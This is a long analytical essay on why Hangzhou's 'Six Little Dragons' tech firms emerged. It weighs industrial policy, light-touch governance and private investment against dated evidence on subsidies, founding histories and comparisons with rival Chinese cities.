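# Hangzhou's "Six Little Dragons" and the debate over what produced them

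## The six firms and how the argument about them began

Hangzhou's "Six Little Dragons" are six Chinese technology companies: the AI developer DeepSeek, the robot makers Unitree and Deep Robotics, the video game studio Game Science, the design-software company Manycore, and BrainCo, which makes devices that read brain signals. The informal label became popular in January 2025, and within weeks officials, journalists and economists in China were arguing over why these firms had appeared in Hangzhou. Some credit industrial policy, meaning government action to build up chosen industries through plans, subsidies, cheap land or rent, tax relief and public investment. Others credit a local government that mostly left firms alone, or the private investors who funded them.

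Hangzhou, home of the e-commerce company Alibaba, is the capital of Zhejiang, a province on China's east coast just south of Shanghai. Three levels of local government are relevant here: the province, the city, and its districts, such as Binjiang, Xihu and Gongshu. Each level has its own Communist Party secretary, plans and spending, so "the Hangzhou government" in a newspaper article can refer to any of the three. Game Science, for instance, received rent relief under a Xihu district scheme.

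### Six firms with uneven ties to the city

Most of the founding years below come from Sixth Tone's *Meet China's 'Six Little Dragons'* (2025), a short profile of the group.

| Firm | Founded | Founders | Known for | Tie to Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manycore (Qunhe) | 2011 | Huang Xiaohuang, Chen Hang, Zhu Hao | 3D design software | Based in the city |
| Game Science | 2014 | Feng Ji, Yang Qi | The game *Black Myth: Wukong* | Headquarters in Shenzhen, office in Hangzhou |
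| BrainCo (Qiangnao) | 2015 | Han Bicheng | Brain–computer interfaces | Began in the United States, Hangzhou office from 2018 |
| Unitree | 2016 | Wang Xingxing | Four-legged and humanoid robots | Headquarters in Binjiang district |
| Deep Robotics (Yunshenchu) | 2017 | Zhu Qiuguo, Li Chao | Four-legged robots for inspection and rescue | Headquarters in the city |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng | Large language models | Parent company registered in Gongshu district, large operation in Beijing |

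At least two of the six firms began outside Hangzhou, although Jiang (2025), in *Hangzhou provides 'sunshine, rain and dew' for enterprises to thrive*, asked why they were "all born in Hangzhou". Feng Ji and six colleagues left the internet company Tencent in 2014 to start Game Science, which still has its headquarters in Shenzhen, the southern city where Tencent is based. The team that made *Black Myth* later moved to Hangzhou, where life was slower and cheaper. Qian recounts in *How Hangzhou Spawned Deepseek and Unitree* that BrainCo came out of Harvard's Innovation Lab while Han was a postgraduate there. Han opened the Hangzhou office three years later.

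It is harder to say where DeepSeek is based. A footnote in Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons* places the company's most important operations "likely" in Beijing, and some of the records are consistent with that. Exovera's *DeepSeek (深度求索)* (2025), a profile built on Chinese company records, lists four people in the social insurance scheme at the Hangzhou parent company. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'*, the Beijing subsidiary has between 100 and 499 employees and was established slightly before its parent. But the figure of four covers a single legal entity, and DeepSeek's intellectual property is spread over five companies, two of them in Hangzhou. The stronger claim that Beijing is the "true" headquarters comes from online forums and remains unsubstantiated. It is probably safest to describe DeepSeek as a company with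 two centres.

Qian notes that almost all of the founders have ties to universities in Zhejiang, though these ties are old. Liang graduated from Zhejiang University eight years before founding High-Flyer, the Hangzhou hedge fund that created and funded DeepSeek. Wang Xingxing earned his bachelor's degree in the province, then left for a master's in Shanghai and a job at the drone maker DJI.

The Jamestown Foundation's widely cited analysis of the six dates DeepSeek's founding to 2019, which is four years too early. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023) reported in May 2023 that the fund had just named its new organisation DeepSeek, and Exovera dates the Hangzhou company's founding to 17 July 2023. The error matters because, by the Jamestown Foundation's account, 2019 was also when Zhejiang adopted its chain leader system (a senior official takes responsibility for an industry's whole supply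 chain and works with its leading firms) and Hangzhou began to fund basic AI research. The wrong date therefore makes DeepSeek look like a product of that year's policies. The policies did come first, but anyone who credits them has to show how they affected a company founded four years later.

### How the label spread

BBC Chinese's *杭州六小龙* (2025) gives the usual account of how the group got its name. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. Unitree's robots danced on national television at the Spring Festival Gala, and in February Xi Jinping invited the founders of both companies to a symposium with private entrepreneurs in Beijing. The media then noticed that both firms came from Hangzhou, found others like them, and named the group.

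The name is a little older than that. Delegates at Zhejiang's provincial legislative meetings were already discussing the "Hangzhou Six Tigers" by 15 January, five days before R1, according to the Hangzhou government's *Lawmakers, political advisors discuss Hangzhou's potential for shaping next 20 years* (2025). The list had the same six firms, and a second nickname, "Mysterious Oriental Force", was also in use. *Black Myth* had already sold 20 million copies in its first month the previous summer, and the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou's 'Six Tigers' lead way in global tech innovation* also cites Unitree's B2-W robot dog and DeepSeek's earlier V3 model.

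An explanation for the firms' success appeared at the same time as the name. At the January meetings Kong Chunhao, who runs the science and technology corridor in the west of the city, said their success "reflects Zhejiang's persistence". Luo (2025), in *破解"杭州六小龙"腾飞密码*, found that half of the six were in that corridor and also quoted Kong as saying that the firms had emerged naturally after years of planning. Kong may be right, but the official who runs the corridor has an obvious interest in that explanation.

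The events of the next few weeks made the group famous. Sixth Tone reported that within a week of R1's release, cloud providers including Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei were offering the model to customers. At the Gala, which Beijing Review (2025) dates to 28 January, 16 of Unitree's humanoid robots performed a folk dance called yangge. China Daily's *Innovation reshapes China's digital landscape* puts the Gala's audience at more than a billion. Wang Xingxing was among the entrepreneurs who spoke at Xi's symposium, the first of its kind in six years. Premier Li Qiang later used the phrase "Six Little Dragons" in a keynote speech at the China Development Forum, as All About Industries reported.

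DeepSeek kept some distance from all this. When Zhejiang's party secretary, Wang Hao, held a technology symposium in mid-February, Unitree, BrainCo and Alibaba Cloud attended, but DeepSeek did not. Trivium China's *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025) guessed, plausibly, that the company had declined. The six firms first appeared together on one stage in November 2025, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. According to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025), every founder came in person except DeepSeek's.

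The nickname had been used before. Fortune (2025) recalls an earlier set of "little dragons", computer-vision companies such as SenseTime and Megvii, and The Information used "six little dragons" for a different group, six AI start-ups that included MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. In March, Beijing Review was still calling the Hangzhou companies the "Six Tigers of Hangzhou". The six Hangzhou companies had no common owner or programme. They were grouped together because they became famous at about the same time and had some connection with the city.

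### Other cities ask why not them

Delegations began travelling to Hangzhou. In February, about a hundred people in seven or eight groups visited Deep Robotics every day. Many of the groups were government study tours, and a manager told Chongqing Shangbao (2025) that the number of visitors had broken the automatic door.

The sharpest self-criticism came from Nanjing, the capital of neighbouring Jiangsu province. Between 7 and 10 February the provincial newspaper, Xinhua Daily, ran three articles and then a fourth, which Cang (2025), in *Article sparks discussion on Nanjing vs Hangzhou*, went through in turn. "Why Did DeepSeek Appear in Hangzhou?" praised the city's industrial chain and its treatment of entrepreneurs. The second article asked why Nanjing could not produce its own six dragons, and answered that Hangzhou tolerated failure better and that its venture capitalists took more risk.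 The third turned to output: Nanjing's economy had reached 1.85 trillion yuan in 2024, but Hangzhou's was now 336 billion yuan larger. In the fourth, the paper told Nanjing to shed its "institutional flavor" and worried aloud about its place among the ten largest city economies. (It kept the place. The Nanjing Municipal Bureau of Statistics' *南京市2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026) reports output of 1.94 trillion yuan for 2025 and a position still in the top ten.)

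Qian instead concludes from the same Jiangsu coverage that Nanjing's firms pay too little attention to customers but can use their close ties to government and established industry. Those ties are hard to distinguish from the "institutional flavor" that the fourth article called for removing.

Jinan, the capital of Shandong province, published its own article on 10 February. According to Qian's summary, officials there thought their innovation policies were already much like Hangzhou's, except that Hangzhou put money into firms other than national champions and avoided bubbles. They also faulted Hangzhou for a brain drain and weak regulation, and warned against copying the whole model. Two days later Hefei Daily asked on its front page what Hefei had that compared with DeepSeek. It answered that Hangzhou had moved its resources quickly from the internet economy to AI, and that Hefei should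 do more in the industries it was already developing, such as electric vehicles, solar power and biopharmaceuticals, and spend more on its own leading university.

Guangdong, the southern province that contains Shenzhen, had reacted first. Its party secretary, Huang Kunming, told a provincial conference in early February that DeepSeek was "shaking up the American AI giants", as translated in MEMRI's *Huang Kunming, CCP Guangdong Party Secretary Praises DeepSeek* (2025). Sixth Tone reported that Huang's New Year speech named three technology companies, Huawei, DeepSeek and Unitree. Only Huawei, which is based in Shenzhen, was from Guangdong. Li (2025), in *DeepSeek aftermath*, advised Shenzhen to build closer links between universities and firms and to back niche specialities such as robotics. Li lists Game Science among the Hangzhou six but does not mention that its headquarters were always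 in Shenzhen.

Xinhua Daily concluded from the six companies that government was too involved in Nanjing, while the same companies were cited in Hefei as a reason to build up chosen industries.

### Three explanations and three tests

The answers on offer come down to three.

- **Industrial policy.** Zhejiang, Hangzhou and its districts built up the conditions for these firms over many years with plans, subsidies and public investment, which is the Jamestown Foundation's view.
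- **The light-touch approach.** Local officials served firms on request and did not steer what they made, as Qian argues and as the economist Lu Ming urged on other cities that February.
- **Private money.** The firms grew because private backers paid for long research, High-Flyer in DeepSeek's case and venture capital in Unitree's.

People often combine these explanations. Sixth Tone credits both the officials' restraint and the rent subsidies, which are compatible. But each explanation includes claims that readers can check against dates, sums of money and shareholdings, and three tests help with this.

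Several popular explanations for the firms' success fail because the supposed cause came after it. In February 2025 Hangzhou announced a rise in its annual budget from 49 billion to 50.2 billion yuan to support companies like DeepSeek and Unitree, according to the Hangzhou government (2025), but that money came too late to have produced DeepSeek's R1. Some private capital also came too late. Zhejiang drew more venture capital than any other province in 2024, but Qian points out that it arrived after Game Science and Unitree had begun to attract national attention.

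Even if a city runs a generous programme, a given company may never have joined it, or may have received only a trivial sum. The Jamestown Foundation counts Unitree among the start-ups helped in the first five years of Project Eagle, Hangzhou's programme of grants and support for technology start-ups. But the city launched the programme in 2010, and Unitree was founded in 2016, after that period. Unitree may well have received help later, but showing that would require a dated payment or contract.

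One test of a proposed cause is whether comparable cities lacked it. If Nanjing or Jinan had the same thing but produced no similar firms, it was not enough by itself. Universities are a weak explanation by this test, since by Qian's count Zhejiang has one university in the national elite group known as Project 211, against 11 in Jiangsu and 26 in Beijing. Subsidies are also somewhat doubtful, because Sixth Tone calls them common nationwide and Jinan considered its own policies similar. But this is the least decisive of the three tests, because a subsidy could be useless in Jinan and still have mattered in Hangzhou, where Alibaba had already attracted engineers and investors.

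### Starting from the winners

The tests are needed because people put these six firms together after at least some of them had succeeded, and then looked for what they had in common. Wu (2025), in *China calls for more 'small dragons'*, was holding them up as a model for the country by 12 February. Huang and Yuan, in *人文经济学视角的中国"杭州六小龙"创新发展模式研究*, derive a model of urban development from them.

To judge whether a government award helps firms succeed, a mayor in Jinan would need to compare the success rate of firms that get it with that of firms that don't. Knowing that all six dragons had held the award would not provide that comparison. For example, China's science ministry certifies companies as "high-tech enterprises", which makes them eligible for tax breaks, funding and other help. A DeepSeek affiliate, High-Flyer Technology, received the certificate in 2020 and again in 2023, and the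 Jamestown Foundation's article on predicting the next DeepSeek treats such recognition as an early sign of promise. But according to a note to the same article, 8,463 Zhejiang companies had the certificate in 2020 and 13,191 had it in 2023. If all six dragons had held one in 2023, they would have made up fewer than one in two thousand of those companies. The certificate might still help, but we can't tell without knowing how the other thirteen thousand holders and the firms without one fared.

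The founders' testimony has the same gap. Jiang reports that all six firms praise Hangzhou's business environment, and they may mean it. Founders whose companies closed in the same incubators may or may not agree. If they do, the environment was pleasant but did not decide who succeeded.

The grouping also makes Hangzhou look better by counting any famous firm with an address there, even if the firm has addresses elsewhere. A partisan could defend crediting Game Science to Shenzhen, BrainCo to Harvard and DeepSeek to Beijing, which would leave Hangzhou with three companies, two of which make robot dogs. Dividing them this way would be unfair to Hangzhou, where the *Black Myth* team did its work and DeepSeek's parent fund is based, but it would be no more arbitrary than the original list.

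A better test would start from a list of companies drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed. Zhejiang may have unintentionally made such a list in December 2025, when it named 96 "new little dragon" companies, 59 of them in Hangzhou (Zhejiang Daily, 2025). In some years, researchers will be able to count how many of the 96 succeeded and compare them with similar firms that the province did not choose. The comparison will be imperfect, because officials presumably chose companies that already looked strong and may well favour them from now on.

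## What the province, city and districts planned and paid for

Two essays from March 2025 make the main case for industrial policy. The Jamestown Foundation attributes the firms' success in part to more than twenty years of government support, and calls "party-state steerage" an essential ingredient. The essay in The Diplomat makes a milder argument, that local governments "actually incubated" DeepSeek by building places where start-ups could survive failure.

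To show that officials steered the firms, there should be cases in which they chose a company or changed what it made. The claim that officials incubated the firms needs only evidence that rent relief, money or staff reached the firms early, when they needed help.

### The province: strategies and coordination

Both essays start with Xi Jinping, who was Zhejiang's party secretary from 2002 to 2007. In those years the province introduced "Digital Zhejiang", a plan to modernise industry with information technology, and the "Eight-Eight Strategy", which paired each of eight provincial advantages with an action to develop it. One advantage was Zhejiang's clusters of specialised local industry, and the province promoted industrial bases and manufacturing hubs to build on them. The Jamestown Foundation adds that research spending in Zhejiang rose more than fourfold over the period, to 28 billion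 yuan. But provincial totals normally include companies' own research spending, so the figure overstates what the government paid.

The authorities later used "characteristic towns", small districts each devoted to one industry. According to The Diplomat, these towns and the older industrial parks offered start-ups land and rent subsidies, tax incentives and help with recruitment.

The chain leader system is mainly a way to coordinate an industry, not to fund it. The city of Changsha, in Hunan province, introduced it in 2017, two years before Zhejiang became the first province to adopt it. The chain leader, an official or sometimes the head of an industry association, argues for the industry's needs, while a "chain master", usually a leading local company, coordinates the firms in the market. In principle, a robot maker that can't get a component can turn to someone in government whose job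 is to help. The Jamestown Foundation sees the system as an extension of party-state control, but it gives no example of a chain leader helping or directing any of the six. The system seems to suit robot makers, which need many physical parts and suppliers, better than game studios or developers of language models.

Zhejiang's Department of Economy and Information Technology handles day-to-day industrial planning. Neither essay links any of the department's decisions to any of the six firms.

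### The city: start-up grants, laboratories and graduates

Under Project Eagle, the city works with incubators and accelerators to find promising technology start-ups, especially those founded by graduates and by Chinese returning from abroad. The programme began in 2010 and supported 1,000 start-ups in its first five years. The city also made the "information economy" its "No. 1 project" in 2014 (Huanqiu, 2025, *杭州为何能诞生"六小龙"*), well before most local governments had an AI policy.

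The West Science and Technology Corridor is a 33-kilometre belt of laboratories, companies and government agencies. Luo reports that it contains Zhejiang's only national laboratory, two large scientific facilities and 28 national key laboratories, 68% of the province's total. The corridor includes AI Town, where BrainCo has its offices.

Hangzhou subsidised graduates as well as companies. In 2017 it became the first Chinese city to offer them living subsidies, according to *How do local governments fuel private sector growth?* (Zhang, 2025). By 2019 new arrivals could get a one-off payment of 10,000 yuan if they had a bachelor's degree, 30,000 for a master's and 100,000 for a doctorate. Any of the six firms, including DeepSeek, could have benefited when hiring, but so could every other employer in the city.

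### The districts: rent relief and spending quotas

Much of the practical help came from the districts. In Xihu, digital-content companies, including game studios, could get up to 100% of their rent subsidised or waived for as long as three years. Binjiang, where Unitree has its headquarters, sets aside at least 15% of its annual expenditure for high-tech industries. That quota applies to the district's whole budget and doesn't show how much any one company received.

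Yuhang district, on the western side of the city, gives rent and research subsidies after a simple review. The founder of a software company there told Luo that the money had eased the pressure of its first years. In 2024 the district's online platform listed 618 policies and recorded 142,300 payouts to companies. A programme this large looks more like general support for business than an attempt to pick winners.

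### What reached each firm

Local support for **Game Science** is among the better documented. In 2018 the studio moved part of its operations to Yichuang Town, a specialised park in Xihu next to a campus of the China Academy of Art, and recruited artists there for *Black Myth: Wukong*. The Diplomat reports that its founder called local policy support a key reason for the move. Zhang writes that Hangzhou gave the studio rent subsidies of up to 100% over three years, without giving a sum, and tax reductions of more than 28 million yuan in 2023. The tax relief came the year before the game's release, when it would have been most useful to the studio. National rules determine China's main tax breaks for technology firms, so some of this relief may not have been Hangzhou's doing.

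**BrainCo** is the clearest example of officials choosing a particular company. In 2018 a delegation from Hangzhou Future Sci-Tech City, a government-funded incubator, found the team working in a basement in Boston. One of BrainCo's partners recalled showing the visitors rough prototypes. The delegation invited the company to Hangzhou and offered reduced rent and other help. Han Bicheng, the founder, later said that recruiters from Yuhang district had come when few people had heard of brain–computer interfaces, and that the district also helped to bring in leading specialists. BrainCo was already three years old, so officials did not create the company or its technology, but they influenced where it grew and perhaps whether it grew.

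**Unitree** was founded on 26 August 2016, according to its prospectus (2026), too late for Project Eagle's first five years. The Jamestown Foundation writes that Unitree "likely" received subsidies from Binjiang, which is plausible, but it does not identify any payment.

Zhang makes the more important claim that a state-owned platform in Hangzhou saved Unitree in 2017 by putting in "several hundreds of thousands of U.S. dollars" (a few million yuan) when the company had run out of money and had no products to show for it. Huanqiu says that "financing from Hangzhou" revived the company, but mentions neither a state investor nor a sum.

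Unitree's filings do not identify the investor. Wang Xingxing owned the whole company when it began. The next list of shareholders, in an English translation of the March 2026 draft prospectus posted by saranormous (2026), is from the start of 2022. Its eleven names include Wang, an employee shareholding vehicle and a fund of the venture capital firm Sequoia China, but none is recognisable as a Hangzhou state platform. The platform could have sold its shares by then, made a loan, or invested through another fund on the list. The rescue may well have happened, and if it did, it is the best single piece of evidence for industrial policy, because a small amount of public money arrived when the company might have closed. But the story rests on press accounts from after Unitree became famous, which don't name the investor or give an exact sum.

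The figures for recent years are firmer. The grant figures below come from the March draft, and those for revenue and research spending come from the updated prospectus of May 2026.

| Unitree, million yuan | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 392.8 | 1,699.3 |
| Research and development | 70.0 | 145.0 |
| Non-recurring government grants | 9.9 | 18.0 |
| Grants as a share of revenue | 2.5% | 1.1% |
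| Grants as a share of research spending | 14% | 12% |

These figures are a minimum, because the "non-recurring" line leaves out cheap rent and tax relief. Under Chinese disclosure rules, it also leaves out routine grants that are closely tied to a company's normal business and follow fixed standards. Even so, the grants look modest beside the 885 million yuan that Unitree raised by selling new shares in 2024, some of them to state-backed funds. The accounts in the draft go back only to 2022, so they can't show whether grants mattered more earlier, in 2017 or 2018, when a million yuan would have gone much further.

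**DeepSeek** is the weakest case. There is no documented direct support for the company before 2025, such as a grant, rent subsidy or public investment. The Diplomat's essay on who incubated DeepSeek offers only that its founder attended Zhejiang's best university, that its core staff came from top universities, and that its district has tens of thousands of start-ups and several high-tech parks. A High-Flyer affiliate's tax status may have been worth something, but the certificate alone does not show how much. Undisclosed help is possible, but the claim that local government incubated DeepSeek relies on the general environment.

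Neither essay names a payment to **Deep Robotics** or **Manycore**.

### If other cities had the same subsidies

Zhang challenges the subsidy explanation by pointing out that other Chinese cities have the same policies. According to the Carnegie Endowment, after the central government published its national AI plan in 2017, provinces and cities competed to become AI hubs, writing their own strategies, building research parks and offering generous subsidies.

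One reply is that Hangzhou started earlier and kept going. In *Six Little Dragons*, Sun (2026) credits decades of consistent policy since the city made the digital economy its priority. Sun also quotes Chen Li, a researcher at the Beijing think tank Anbound, who argues that local funds filled a gap that private investors had left in early-stage technology. Sun adds that such funds backed "several" of the six but doesn't say which, when or with how much, so it is hard to tell whether they invested early or only once the firms looked safe.

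The Diplomat instead contrasts Hangzhou with Shenzhen, which has an eighth of the land and gives most of its industrial plots to large companies. At the first land auction of 2024, the carmaker BYD took a site of 1.04 million square metres. According to the essay, this left start-ups in Shenzhen with little room except as suppliers to large companies. The point about land is reasonable and may help explain why Game Science moved its *Black Myth* team. But Game Science started in Shenzhen and kept its headquarters there, so the city can't have been that hostile to start-ups.

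Li Daokui, an economist at Tsinghua University whom Zhang quotes, praises Hangzhou's policies on talent and investment but credits Alibaba and the online industry around it with setting the city apart. That defends Hangzhou more than it defends industrial policy, because if the same subsidies worked better near Alibaba, a city that copies only the subsidies should expect weaker results.

Hefei, in neighbouring Anhui province, pursued a more deliberate industrial policy, committing large sums to individual companies. In 2008 the city committed a third of its annual fiscal revenue to attract the display maker BOE, which was losing more than a billion yuan. In 2020 it put 10 billion yuan into the struggling electric-car company NIO. The documented support for the Hangzhou six before 2025 included nothing comparable, and apart from BrainCo's recruitment and the reported Unitree rescue, most of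 it was open to whole classes of companies.

Carnegie also describes China's leaders as "seemingly surprised" by their developers' success. If they were, they are unlikely to have planned for DeepSeek in particular. A defender of industrial policy can reply that a government may sensibly fund a whole field without knowing which company will succeed, much as a venture capitalist does. The Diplomat's essay argues roughly this when it claims that a single outlier like DeepSeek can justify a lot of inefficiency. Beijing also knew of the company, since Premier Li Qiang met Liang Wenfeng in January 2025, before the worldwide excitement over R1 had peaked.

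The reply rebuts the idea that surprise disproves industrial policy. But if one success is enough and any number of failures is acceptable, almost no result could count against the policy. Accepting the reply also means abandoning most of the Jamestown Foundation's claim about steering.

### Whether government investors pick good AI firms

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, provides a comparison that goes beyond the six successful companies. The four economists collected data on government and private venture capital funds in China and compared the AI firms each kind invested in.

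Researchers found that government funds were spread more widely across the country than private funds and invested in firms that had shown weaker signs of performance. Those firms then grew faster than the ones private funds had chosen. Private investors also tended to follow government funds into firms, especially when the fund came from the firm's home area and the firm had looked weak.

The reported Unitree rescue would fit this pattern well, with a local state investor backing a company that had no product and private funds coming in later. The study makes the story more believable and counts against the view that Chinese officials merely waste money on bad firms. It is weaker evidence that the money caused the growth. Firms that start from a low point have more room to improve. Local officials may also know things about a company that outsiders don't, so the fund could be good at choosing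 firms without doing much to help them. The study's national average also can't establish who the missing investor in Unitree was in 2017.

Having a government venture fund did not make Hangzhou unusual. Carnegie reports that Chinese governments set up an average of 238 new venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and that the 2017 plan directed an existing network towards AI.

### What came after the firms were famous

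Much of the spending that articles now link to the six companies is too recent to explain their success. Hangzhou released its action plan for the AI industry in early January 2025, with computing power, large language models and AI applications as priorities. DeepSeek released R1 less than two weeks later. In February the city announced that it would redirect more than 15% of its existing industrial policy funds to "new quality productive forces", the party's term for advanced industries, and to industries of the future. This commitment is separate from Binjiang's older 15% quota.

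In May 2025, a Unitree subsidiary took a 10% stake in a robot testing centre. Two companies linked to local government, Hangzhou High-Tech Innovation Group and Hangzhou Data Group, together hold 86%.

By 2026 the city was trying to produce more such firms. Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Zhejiang steps up to cultivate more 'new technology dragons'*, describe a programme called Runmiao, or "nurturing seedlings". Officials score young technology companies on a points system, and those selected can receive equity investment, loans, subsidies, guarantees and insurance. An associated fund allows up to 20 years for returns. The province wants revenue in its core AI industries to grow by more than 20% in 2026, from over 710 billion yuan in 2025. The province chose its 96 new dragons from nearly 400 candidates, leaving about 300 rejected firms for comparison.

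The Hangzhou newspaper reporters Tong and Shen (2026), in *"六小龙"横空出世一年半*, describe the aim as turning chance sparks of innovation into a method that others can repeat. Their wording implies that the original successes were partly accidental.

Their account also shows how much more specific the help has become. Compute vouchers, which cover part of the cost of renting the processors that AI models run on, are now routine:

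- Shangcheng district pays up to 30% of a company's computing costs, to a total of 20 million yuan per company, and the city's own vouchers can match that support.
- Binjiang pays 50% of the contract when a company uses a local computing centre.
- Yuhang has separate vouchers for computing, models and training data.

Gongshu, DeepSeek's home district, has two large computing clusters, one costing 2.5 billion yuan and the other, built with Alibaba, 15.8 billion. Hangzhou's AI computing capacity had reached 57 exaflops (57 billion billion calculations per second) by July 2026, and officials wanted 75 by the end of the year. A start-up with DeepSeek's ambitions could now point to public support for computing, its largest expense, but no one has shown that DeepSeek itself had such support.

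The city adopted an action plan for 2026–2027 to strengthen the robot supply chain, and a local robot regulation followed in May 2026. The plan targets more than 50 billion yuan in industrial output for 2027. Tong and Shen also report that Hangzhou's cluster of robot companies had already produced 106.8 billion yuan in 2025, over twice the target. The two figures presumably cover different sets of companies, so the target is a poor guide to how fast officials expect the industry to grow.

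## The claim that Hangzhou succeeded by leaving firms alone

In February 2025, four weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the Shanghai Jiao Tong University economist Lu Ming told other cities to copy Hangzhou's habit of "letting go" (*Lu Ming on the lesson for local govts from DeepSeek's emergence*). Lu means that officials should interfere as little as possible in the direction a company takes.

### Lu's argument

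Lu argues that innovation is unpredictable. The closer a field is to the frontier, the more its progress depends on chance, and entrepreneurs find opportunities only by repeated trial and error. Lu's example is DeepSeek. Most people had assumed that computing power was holding Chinese AI back, and few expected a company to get so far through better algorithms. A city's planners would presumably not have expected it either. While China was industrialising, it could learn from what richer countries had done, but a company at the frontier has nobody to copy. Lu concludes that governments can't plan innovation and should leave companies room to find their own way.

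Lu accepts that other cities also have strong universities and supportive policies, but argues that they have no DeepSeek because some of their governments promote innovation without giving companies enough autonomy. This is the weakest step in the argument, since Lu names no city that steered a promising company in the wrong direction. The argument gives officials a good reason not to choose between technologies, but it doesn't show that Hangzhou's officials interfered less than Nanjing's.

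Lu also credits Hangzhou with positioning itself as a centre of the digital economy from the early 2000s and with investing in small, early-stage companies. In Lu's account, the city shows restraint after it invests, by staying out of the companies' daily running. But the city has already chosen which companies to back by then, and DeepSeek, Lu's main example, had no documented public investment before 2025.

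Housing and labour are cheaper in Hangzhou than in Beijing, Shanghai or Shenzhen. Lu blames those cities' high costs on strict residency rules and tight land supply, and advises large cities to build more homes and make residency easier to get. Lower costs may well have helped Hangzhou, and they fit the *Black Myth* team's reasons for moving. But they are a separate cause from government restraint, because a city could build many homes and still direct what its companies make. Qian adds that a Hangzhou household registration is less attractive than one in Beijing or Shanghai, because top universities reserve more places for local students. In 2024 Peking and Tsinghua universities admitted 580 of Beijing's 68,000 students and only 380 of Zhejiang's 405,000. Hangzhou may find it easier to grant residency freely because newcomers gain less from it.

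### Officials as waiters

Qian uses the term "flexible governance", from Liang Chunxiao of the Pangoal Institute, to describe how Hangzhou's officials deal with companies. They call themselves "waiters" and even "nannies". Qian says they were humbler and wanted private companies more because Hangzhou had no cluster of state research institutes, no traditional national champions and little heavy industry. The attitude has roots in the 1980s, when Zhejiang was among the first provinces to encourage private enterprise. Qian suggests that DeepSeek might have had less creative space in a city of greater strategic importance.

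The local rule has at least two wordings. Zhang gives it as "no request, no interference", meaning that officials wait until a company asks. In Jiang's version, officials are proactive when necessary and non-intrusive when not. This restricts them very little, because they can step in without being asked whenever they think it necessary.

Unitree's experience fits the first wording. According to Qian, the company urgently needed to protect its intellectual property, and Hangzhou introduced a fast-track service that checks patent applications in advance. Officials visited the company to explain the service. Faster patents help a firm whose rivals can buy its robot dog and take it apart, but the service gave officials no say in the robot's design.

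Game Science got more varied help while developing *Black Myth*. The local government assisted with licence applications, introduced the studio to animation companies and arranged daily meal deliveries to its cafeteria. The meals probably saved the team some time but are unlikely to have made a decisive difference. The introductions came closest to affecting the game itself, although the studio presumably chose which companies to work with.

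Officials sometimes approached companies first. The delegation that found BrainCo in its Boston basement had gone there to recruit. Jason King, whose company makes diagnostic technology for traditional Chinese medicine, told CNA in *From robot dogs to AI doctors* (2026) that officials get in touch when a subsidy is ready and ask King to apply, and that the money then arrives almost instantly. King has worked in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangzhou and considers Hangzhou the most supportive. *Hangzhou unveils 2025 reform list to build China's top business environment* (2025) reports that the city added 110 measures that June to the more than 800 it had introduced since 2018.

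A government this active, which also gave rent relief and made public investments, was not leaving firms alone in the ordinary sense. "Light touch" can only mean that officials did not choose the six firms' products or technical direction. That narrower claim holds up fairly well. Even the Jamestown Foundation gives no example of an official telling one of the firms what to make, though such an instruction might never become public.

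Government may really have stepped back on market entry. An essay in The Diplomat credits Premier Li Qiang with reforms that significantly reduced barriers to entering local markets while he was Zhejiang's governor from 2013 to 2016. The reforms came early enough to have helped Unitree, Deep Robotics and DeepSeek get started, but Manycore was founded in 2011, before Li took office. The essay also doesn't identify any licence or fee that Li removed. And because the reforms were provincial, they might help to explain why Zhejiang did better than Jiangsu, but not why the firms gathered in Hangzhou instead of Ningbo, another large city in Zhejiang.

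### Whether Hangzhou differed from its rivals

The best-known measure in Hangzhou's favour is an annual survey in which private companies rate the business environment, run by the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, the official body for private business. Huanqiu reported in February 2025 that Hangzhou had come first among cities five years in a row. In December 2025 Zhejiang ranked first in the country for its markets, rule of law, innovation and government services, according to *Zhejiang's business environment draws attention* (2026).

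Companies know whether local officials get in their way, so the survey result is some evidence. But the survey, like the founders' praise, leaves out companies that have closed, and a company that receives prompt subsidies may rate its city highly whether or not officials steer it. Neither report gives scores, so Hangzhou's lead over the next city could be large or trivial. The provincial government put the 2025 result in its annual work report, which gives officials an interest in the ranking and might lead some companies to give higher ratings.

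An academic index puts Hangzhou much lower. *中国城市营商环境* (Zhang Sanbao, Li Jiarui and Zhang Zhixue, 2025) scored 296 Chinese cities from 2017 to 2022 on 23 indicators, including start-ups, patents, electricity supply, the size of government and income from fines. The cities most relevant to the argument ranked as follows on average over the six years:

| City | Rank among 296 cities |
|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 3 |
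| Shanghai | 4 |
| Jinan | 6 |
| Ningbo | 8 |
| Hangzhou | 10 |
| Nanjing | 11 |

So Jinan, whose officials wondered in 2025 what they could learn from Hangzhou, had scored better during the years when most of the six firms were growing. Nanjing was one place behind. This index is also a flawed test of restraint. It partly measures wealth (a city's rank correlates at 0.69 with its rank for output per person), and the researchers weighted topics by how often a national regulation mentions them. None of the indicators measures whether officials tell companies what to make. Still, anyone who cites the federation's survey as proof of Hangzhou's advantage has to explain why the advantage doesn't appear in a broader set of measures.

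Other cities also provide these services. Zhang Sanbao and colleagues recommend Guangzhou and Nanning alongside Hangzhou as models for fast patent review. 新民晚报 (2025) reports that the Shanghai authorities want every industry to have a list of inspections that officials should not carry out without cause. Shanghai also uses data to find small companies that qualify for support and pays them directly, much as King describes Hangzhou doing.

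The Diplomat is more specific when it contrasts Hangzhou with Shenzhen, which favoured large companies over start-ups. The essay cites demand as well as land, noting that Shenzhen's chip industry relies heavily on orders from Huawei and BYD.

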